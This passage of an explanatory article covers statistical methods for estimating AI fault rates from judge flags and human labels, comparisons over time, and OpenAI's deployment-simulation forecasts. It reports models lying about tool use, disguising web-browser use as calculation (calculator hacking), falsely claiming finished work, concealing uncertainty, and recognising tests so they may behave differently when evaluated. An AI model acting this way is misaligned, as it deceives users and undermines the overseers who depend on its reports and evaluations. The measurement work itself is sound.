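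Zhang and colleagues also give an example where the check does flag something. If it flagged 10% of conversations and had a sensitivity of about 20%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its specificity. They warn against treating this as a measurement. The specificity is assumed, and the 20% is the share of recurring fault patterns that the check caught, while the flag rate is a share of conversations. The formula works only if sensitivity, specificity and the flag rate all use the same unit. The scripted conversations also contained more of the faults the check was worst at catching than ordinary traffic would.

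### Labels alone can be better

Since the shop needs human labels to correct the judge, it could estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels-only estimate, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge. When their condition is applied to the shop's judge, the corrected estimate has more than twice the variance of an estimate from counting faults in the same random sample of labelled replies. The judge would need a specificity of about 98.8% for the two estimates to be equally precise.

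They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The condition is easier to meet when the rate is near 50%, as it often is in such comparisons, than when faults are rare.

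### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, combines the reviewers' count with the judge's flags. Reviewers label a random sample of the logs, and the judge labels everything. The estimate is:

prevalence = fault rate in the sample + (flag rate in all logs − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find 27 faulty (2.7%). The judge flags 4.6% of this sample and 5.0% of all replies, so the sample seems to contain slightly fewer faults than the logs as a whole. PPI adds the 0.4-point difference to the reviewers' rate, which gives an estimate of 3.1%. Subtracting the judge's 1.9-point overcount in the sample (4.6% against 2.7%) from its 5.0% rate on all replies gives the same result.

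This works even if the judge is inaccurate. If the judge overstated the rate by 20 percentage points everywhere, the excess would appear in both flag rates and cancel out. But the sample must be random, or drawn with known selection probabilities and weighted accordingly.

The adjustment of 0.4 points gives every flag full weight, even though about half the flags are false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. For yes-or-no labels and a very large log, the best weight is the fault rate among flagged replies minus the fault rate among unflagged ones. If the judge flagged 22 of the 27 faulty replies and 24 of the 973 sound ones, the weight is 22/46 − 5/954, or 0.47, and the estimate is 2.9%. Averaging the fault rates of the flagged and unflagged reviewed replies, weighted by each group's share of the log, gives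 exactly the same estimate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 2.7% | ±1.00 |
| PPI | 3.1% | ±1.05 |
| PPI++ | 2.9% | ±0.80 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2% | ±1.33 |

Plain PPI is slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. PPI++ avoids this because it can reduce a poor judge's weight towards zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a well-chosen weight, PPI++ is never less precise than labels alone.

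*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the judge's labels explain. In the shop's sample R² is about 0.37, so its 1,000 reviews combined with the judge are about as informative as 1,600 reviews without it. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 labels.

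*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals can also be too narrow when analysts correct a predictor with the same labels they used to build it, so the shop can't correct its judge with the labels it used to tune it. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose what people label, reports that on a dataset of rare events its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. At a fault rate of 0.3%, the shop's 1,000 reviews would contain about three faulty replies, too few to trust any of the margins in the table.

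### Which method is more precise

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. With yes-or-no labels and the best weight, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. Both results assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the same traffic.

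The difference grows as the judge gets worse, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies every error in its inputs. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with about 40 to 50 labelled votes per comparison. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

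These conditions were hard for any correction, because the judges were poor and there were very few labels. But even in the shop's example, with a J of 0.79 and 1,000 labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the PPI++ one. The shop would need nearly three times as many labels to match the PPI++ width with Rogan–Gladen.

### Reusing old labels

The argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it can reduce the need for new labels later. It needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a company could reuse next month or for a new model if they stayed the same. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI can't safely reuse old labels even when sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

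To see why, suppose the shop's judge keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97%, but the true fault rate rises from 2.7% to 10%. The flag rate rises from 5.1% to 10.7%. With the old calibration set, and ignoring sampling error, the methods give:

| Method | Estimate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |
| PPI | 8.3% |
| PPI++ | 5.1% |

PPI subtracts the old overcount of 2.4 points, but the judge overcounts by only 0.7 points at the new fault rate. PPI++ does worse because its low weight keeps the estimate close to the old rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the calibration set and the new data. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

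This is a good reason not to use PPI with old labels. But if the shop labels a fresh random sample each month, the PPI estimate is unbiased however much the traffic or the judge has changed. The shop has to either pay for new labels or assume that the judge makes the same errors on new traffic as on old.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that no choice of weight avoids this. Setting the weight to 1/J makes PPI++ work with another model's labels, but the formula then becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen. For the shop's judge, the weight would rise from about 0.4 to 1.3, so the method would amplify differences in the flag rate instead of damping them. Any estimator that shares a calibration set between models has the same problem.

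### Judges whose errors change

A judge's error rates are averages over the replies in the calibration set. If the judge does worse on long conversations, those averages will change when conversations get longer, even if the judge stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web tasks. On the shortest third of task records, the judges marked 84% to 88% of successful tasks as successful. On the longest, including those cut off at a length limit, they did so for only 18% to 48%. Length may not be the cause, since longer tasks are probably harder too.

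Ameur and colleagues derive the error that results from carrying old rates over to a new system:

bias = [prevalence × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (old specificity − new specificity)] ÷ old J

Suppose the shop tries a second tool with the same true fault rate of 2.6%. On this tool's replies, the judge has 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 7.0% of them. With the error rates measured on the first tool, the shop would estimate a fault rate of 5.2% and wrongly conclude that the second tool was twice as faulty as the first. J is 0.77 for both tools, so comparing J would not reveal the problem. For rare faults, the shop has to compare specificity directly.

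Ameur and colleagues tested this on partly simulated data for four AI systems. They gave Rogan–Gladen the judge's exact average error rates for the calibration data, so the only remaining problem was that those rates didn't match the judge's error rates on each system. The estimates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs produced the correct ranking of the four systems. With a PPI-style method that used human labels for a random sample from each system, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

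They also tried measuring the judge's errors separately for 48 combinations of length, task type and amount of tool use, which takes a great many labels. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new traffic fell in combinations that had at least five faulty and five sound examples, and even with 4,800, only 80% did. The corrected estimate was off by an average of 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 with 4,800. Randomly checking 12% of the new traffic kept the average error at about 2 points.

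*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found such differences when judges graded real AI systems. In 26.7% of comparisons between two systems that had failed the same tasks, the judge wrongly accepted one system's failures significantly more often than the other's. So a company needs labels from both systems to tell whether its judge treats them differently.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using a calibration set from only one of them. When J was 0.3 for both models, the corrected comparison was unbiased. Bias grew as the judge became better at grading the second model. When J reached 0.6 for that model, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. With labels from each model, PPI++ intervals contained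 the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

When J differed by only 0.05 between the models, shared calibration produced intervals that were too narrow at moderate values of J, and the bias increased as J fell.

Fiedler then used real answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro test, which has an answer key, so the true error rates are known. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. To imitate a company that has labels for its existing model but not for a new one, Fiedler took the calibration labels only from Qwen.

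On biology questions, Gemma was wrong 23.4% of the time and Qwen 28.2%, so Gemma was better by 4.8 points. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with two different judges:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw flags | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

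With shared calibration, the correction put Gemma far behind, and the 95% interval for Mistral Large (−49.3 to −19.4) lay entirely below zero even though the sign was wrong. According to the published error rates, Mistral Large correctly passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It flagged 30.1% of Gemma's answers, many of which were right. But on the labelled answers from Qwen, it almost never flagged a right answer and caught only 39.5% of wrong ones. The formula therefore counted nearly all of Gemma's flagged answers as errors and added many more to account for errors the judge had supposedly missed. The resulting error rate was (0.301 + 0.988 − 1) ÷ (0.395 + 0.988 − 1), or about 75%, more than three times the true one.

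Using labels from each model removed the false confidence but did not fully solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 with Mistral Large, because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval (+5.9 to +23.7) also missed the true value.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, before trusting a shared calibration set. However, a difference too small to detect can still matter when two models are close. Both checks would have clearly flagged a problem in biology, but not in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and the intervals for the difference included zero. With Mistral Large, shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero, although the two models were almost equal.

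### Carrying over T-Tech's error rates

T-Tech's test of its hallucination judge can be used to check whether error rates transfer within one company. Stoianov and colleagues did not use the judge's error rates to correct their results, and they compare systems only under the same judge. The calculation below uses their reported figures but is not a result they published.

Apart from rounding, only one set of counts fits the test's precision (0.83), recall (0.74) and 291 disagreements in 1,025 answers:

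| | Faulty, by human label | Sound, by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 523 | 107 | 630 |
| Judge does not flag | 184 | 211 | 395 |
| Total | 707 | 318 | 1,025 |

These counts also reproduce the published kappa of 0.378. They give a specificity of 66% (211 out of 318) for the judge, though rounding in the published figures could change this by about two percentage points.

A judge with a specificity of 66% flags about 34% of sound answers and an even larger share of faulty ones, so it should flag at least a third of any set of answers. But the same judge flagged only 8.6% of the deployed system's answers on past conversations, and 7.1% on a later sample. Putting 8.6% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of −62%. When faults are rare, chance can produce a negative estimate, but not one close to −62%.

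Correcting the human labels helps but doesn't solve the problem. The researchers' 110 corrections raise the judge's specificity to about 81%, so we would expect it to flag at least 19% of any set of answers. That is still more than twice the share it flagged.

If the 67 unsupported but harmless additions also count as faults, the judge made no false alarms in the test and its sensitivity was about 85%. The corrected rate is then 0.086 ÷ 0.85, or about 10%. This rate is at least possible, but it depends on counting harmless additions as hallucinations. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity carries over from the test and that the unaudited answers contained no further faults. Any such faults would lower the sensitivity and raise the corrected rate.

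The specificity was therefore 66%, 81% or 100%, depending on which human labels were used. At least the first two can't apply to the deployed system's answers. The test set contained far more faults, and its sound answers may have been harder to judge. To correct the 8.6%, T-Tech would need people to label a random sample of the deployed system's answers using the judge's definition.

### Reporting a corrected rate

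Fiedler's checklist for reports based on AI judges asks for the quantity being estimated, the correction method, the calibration design, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals. Besides the definition, unit, population and period that any rate needs, readers of a corrected rate need at least:

- the judge's raw flag rate and the corrected rate, with the name of the method
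- whether the judge and the reviewers used the same definition and unit
- how the calibration set was chosen, with its dates and model versions, and whether anyone used it to tune the judge
- the four counts of faulty and sound replies that the judge did and did not flag
- a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration labels
- for a comparison, whether each system had its own labels, and how the judge's error rates differed between them

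The shop should also report with the interval whether it fixed the number of labels in advance. If it looks at its estimate after every label and stops when the result seems clear, an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Ameur and colleagues ran simulations in which they recalculated the interval up to 3,000 times, and it contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of runs. They offer a wider interval, called a *confidence sequence*, that remains valid however often someone checks it.

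For the worked example, the shop could write: "The judge flagged 5.0% of 100,000 replies sent in March. We reviewed 1,000 chosen at random and found 27 with a fault. The judge had flagged 22 of those 27 and 24 of the other 973. Using PPI++, we estimate that 2.9% of replies had a fault (95% interval 2.1% to 3.7%)." A reader who prefers another method can calculate every estimate in the earlier table from those counts.

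If J is low, or the only labels come from another system, the shop should publish the rate its reviewers found in whatever random sample they have read, with a wide interval if the sample is small. If they have read none, it can publish the flag rate, but only as a measure of how often the judge flagged something.

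## Comparing rates across models and over time

Even if the shop measures its error rate accurately in March and again in April, it can't assume that its AI caused the difference. Suppose it uses the same model all spring. The rate can still move for any of these reasons:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | A faulty batch of kettles brings more warranty questions |
| Rules | The return period goes from 14 days to 21 |
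| Documents | Someone rewrites the help page on refunds |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) | The shop tells the tool to keep replies under 80 words |
| Judge | The judge's developer replaces the model behind it |
| Reviewers | After a complaint, reviewers start flagging vague answers |

Changes to the questions, rules, documents or system prompt can affect how many customers get a wrong answer, while a new judge or stricter reviewers affect only how many wrong answers the shop counts. The shop needs a dated record of changes to all six, because the rate alone doesn't show which one caused it to move.

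### A change in the mix of questions

Suppose the shop sorts its questions into easy and hard ones:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, share of total | 80% | 60% |
| Easy questions, error rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Hard questions, share of total | 20% | 40% |
| Hard questions, error rate | 10% | 9% |
| Overall error rate | 2.8% | 4.08% |

The tool improved on both kinds of question, but its overall error rate rose by almost half because the share of hard questions doubled. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

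*Standardisation* removes the effect of the question mix by applying April's error rates to March's questions, which gives 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.44%. This is the April figure to compare with March's 2.8%. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates in a young country and an old one. The overall rise of 1.28 points combines a 0.36-point fall from better answers with a 1.64-point rise from harder questions. The 4.08% is still correct as the share of April's questions that got a wrong answer.

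A fall of 0.36 points is also hard to detect. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen replies each month, the 95% interval for the standardised change runs from about −1.6 to +0.9 points. They would have to read more than 12,000 replies a month for the shop to be reasonably sure that the tool had improved at all.

When a tool gets better at one kind of question and worse at another, the choice of mix can determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. If the error rate had gone from 1% to 2% on easy questions and from 10% to 8% on hard ones, the standardised rate would have risen from 2.8% to 3.2% with March's mix but fallen from 4.6% to 4.4% with April's. No calculation can show which is right, so the shop should publish the rate for each group.

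Standardisation adjusts for changes in the share of questions in each group, but not for changes within a group. If April's hard questions were harder than March's, the 9% is not comparable with the 10%. The shop should also define the groups by what the customer asked and not by anything the AI did, such as the length of its reply, because a new model can change that. A kind of question that first appeared in April has no share in March's mix, so the shop has to report it separately.

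### Randomised comparisons

The safest way to compare two versions of a tool is to run both at once and assign customers to them at random, which software companies call an *A/B test*. Both versions then have the same rules and help pages and get, on average, the same questions. The shop should assign customers rather than conversations, because otherwise a customer who got a wrong answer from one version might complain to the other. Reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote a reply, and if a judge does the grading, the shop needs human labels for replies from both versions.

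Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, report two such tests at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. One compared a chatbot for questions about card delivery with its successor, which handles more kinds of card request. The other kept the successor but replaced its model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an open one, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B:

| Change tested | Sessions completed without asking for a person | Customer rating |
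|---|---|---|
| New chatbot | +4.9 points (4.1 to 5.7) | +36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6) |
| New model | +8.8 points (8.0 to 9.7) | −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6) |

The rating is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Neither measure is an error rate, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may also finish without asking for a person. The first test also compared two whole systems that differed in prompts, tools and scope, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

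For an A/B test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, the shop would need to review about 3,800 conversations from each version. If the new version is worse, real customers will also get more wrong answers during the test.

Nubank therefore tries new versions on simulated customers first. A language model plays the customer, and the software returns made-up results for the chatbot's lookups. Alcobaça and colleagues tested this method on four versions of the card-delivery chatbot that had already served real customers. The same AI judge scored 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and their correlation with the real scores was 0.74.

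The paper calls this correlation high, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of real conversations and 22% of simulated ones.

### Fixed sets

To measure the effect of changing judges, the shop can keep a fixed set of old replies and have every new judge score it. Alcobaça and colleagues similarly require any new judge to also score the conversations from the version already in use. If the old judge flags 30 of the 500 replies in the set and the new one flags 45, the shop should re-score March's replies with the new judge before comparing them with April's. When Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on the company's hard test prompts, they recalculated GPT-5's scores because the graders had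 changed since that model's release.

The shop can use the same set to check whether reviewers' habits have changed. Each week, it can mix a few old conversations into the reviewers' work, without saying which, and see whether they still give them the same labels.

To compare models, the shop can instead have each new model answer the same set of customer messages. This set goes out of date as customers ask about new things. If staff keep tuning the tool on these messages, its answers to them will also tend to improve more than its answers to others.

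### Control charts

A *control chart* helps a company decide whether a change from one month to the next is worth investigating. Walter Shewhart developed the method for factories in the 1920s. The shop plots each month's rate around its usual rate p, and draws limits at three standard errors on either side:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a usual rate of 2.8% and 1,000 reviews a month, the limits are about 1.2% and 4.4%. If nothing has changed, about three points in 1,000 will fall outside them. April's 4.08% is inside the limits, so the shop would not investigate it on this evidence. With 2,000 reviews, the upper limit would be 3.9%, and April would be outside. Many companies also investigate a long run of points on the same side of the usual rate, such as eight in a row, because it can reveal a change too small to push a point outside the limits.

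A point outside the limits shows only that something probably changed. The shop has to look for the cause in its record of new rules, prompts and judges, and a separate chart for hard questions would help to rule out a change in the mix of questions. For very rare faults, where most months have no cases, plotting the number of conversations between cases works better.

These limits also assume that the true rate stays constant from month to month, apart from the changes the shop is looking for. If the rate normally drifts, for example with holidays and sales, the chart will raise too many alarms. The shop can then set wider limits based on how much the rate varied in past months.

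### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Before releasing a new model, companies want to know how often it will go wrong with real users. OpenAI's hard test prompts don't measure that rate, and models can recognise many tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations.

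They therefore developed *deployment simulation*, which replays real conversations with the new model:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before.
4. Write a grading instruction for each fault, freeze it, and have an AI judge count the faulty replies. Their share of all the replies is the forecast.
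5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The team's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team forecast the rates of 20 faults for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking was the judge throughout.

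OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind but not made entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

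The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For forbidden content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's hard test prompts. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct for 20 of 27 and the hard prompts for 16.

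Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the extremism test prompts, so the tests gave no prediction for that category, and OpenAI counted this as wrong. Without extremism, the score for large changes is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of fault rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of fault and model.

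These numbers are less impressive next to the simplest forecast, that the new model will have the same rates as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change", with a median error of about 1.5 for both. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model, so almost any sensible forecast will have a high correlation. OpenAI's planned statistical test found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall (p = 0.66).

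The simulation beat "no change" for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
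| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right, and a developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched.

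The simulation does best on large changes, which matter most, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. For eight faults, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, but the rate then moved in the forecast direction for only five. OpenAI uses a better method to predict direction. It compares the new model's simulated rate with a simulated rate for the old model, so any constant error in the simulation largely cancels out.

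The registered forecasts also show how a small mistake can change such a comparison. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error changed the simulation's average performance from slightly better than "no change" to slightly worse.

Deployment simulation can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team ran an automated search of simulated replies only after the model's release, but that search would have found the fault beforehand. The search found no new kind of fault in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the search finds every fault that appears at least ten times in its sample of 700,000. The only evidence for that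 assumption is that the search found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Environment, traffic and ordinary drift

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated system differs from the real one, or because users of the new model write different messages. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release. The gap between the rate in that replay and the actual rate is *environment error*, since the messages are the same. The gap between the rates in the replay on GPT-5.4's conversations and the original replay on GPT-5.2's is *traffic error*.

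Suppose a fault's actual rate is 20 per 100,000, but the measured rate is 10 when the new model replays its own conversations and 15 when it replays the old model's. The replay environment halves the rate, and the older traffic then raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, as some of OpenAI's did, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

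Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of an order. Letting an untested model act on live systems would also risk the damage the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' results in about 120,000 coding tasks by its own staff. A third model then had to tell real task endings from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulating model got the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services.

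Traffic error was smaller, but rates also drift while a single model is in use. The rate of a typical fault varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the faults that varied most. A company that compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could therefore easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model.

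OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so some of the drift may reflect changes to ChatGPT rather than to what users asked. Chance may also contribute, since a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 conversations would appear only about three times a week in 200,000 conversations spread over seven weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, and OpenAI also recommends this.

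The "actual" rates in this study are an AI judge's counts. If the judge missed half of all cases both before and after release, a forecast could look perfect while the true rate was twice as high. A judge that wrongly flagged one sound reply in 10,000 would produce 10 false flags per 100,000, nearly all of the 11.4 that OpenAI reports for help with non-violent crime. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its judge's future flags. Several of the judge's instructions also rely on reading the model's reasoning, so the rates measured with them could fall if a new model simply wrote down less of its reasoning.

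### Replays by outsiders

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay the public ones in WildChat. To test this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

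Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models, adding o3 and GPT-5. Of the WildChat estimates, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects one reply in 100 from one that affects one in 10,000, but not to check a company's claim that a rate fell by 30%. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages, at a rate similar to its production rate, even though users had written those messages more than a year before the model existed.

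Six faults had estimation errors about 37 times as large as those for the other faults. These six often involve tools or long tasks, and they include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so a model has few opportunities to commit such faults there.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge increased the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was much larger for concealing uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how certain the model was. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the WildChat conversations through OpenAI's full set of production safeguards. Outsiders using the model through its API may get a different system prompt and different safeguards, so their errors would probably be larger than these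 figures.

Anyone can use a public collection to compare companies, which is its main attraction. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. Their ranking on the WildChat conversations was almost identical to their ranking in Petri (a correlation of 0.97).

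The judge didn't know which model had written which replies, but it may still have favoured OpenAI's models because they follow policies similar to its own. Sheahan and Carroll, who raise this concern themselves, got nearly the same ranking when they repeated the test with o3 as the judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another developer would have been a better check. Petri's results are somewhat reassuring, though both methods may mostly measure how often models make ordinary mistakes.

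### Checking a company's own figures

Outsiders can at least check the arithmetic behind a company's published rates if the company includes the counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73). If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 30% to 69%, so Astra's flag rate is almost certainly lower, but "half" is a rough estimate.

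Outsiders can also check forecasts that a company publishes in advance. Because OpenAI registered its list of faults, its scoring method and its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on a public site, it could not quietly drop the faults it predicted badly. Anyone can compare the registered versions and repeat the tests with the published rates. OpenAI also published rates of forbidden content for GPT-5.5 that it had estimated before release by replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations. Readers can check those estimates only if OpenAI later publishes the rates from real use, measured with the same judge.

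When a company claims improvement, readers can check whether it re-scored the old model with the current judge, whether both models answered the same questions, and whether it reported rates for each type of question.

None of this shows whether the company sampled its conversations fairly, which ones it left out, or whether its judge labelled them correctly. Checking this requires access to the logs. An auditor could work on the company's own computers so that customers' messages don't leave the company. The auditor should draw the sample directly from the full log instead of accepting one from the company, and have independent reviewers label it without seeing the judge's labels.

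A small audit can show that a claimed error rate is far off. If the shop claimed an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 replies should contain about five errors. Fewer than one in 1,000 such audits would find 15 or more by chance. But the same audit could not distinguish a true rate of 2.9% from a claimed 2.4%, because the expected counts, about 15 and 12 errors, are too close.
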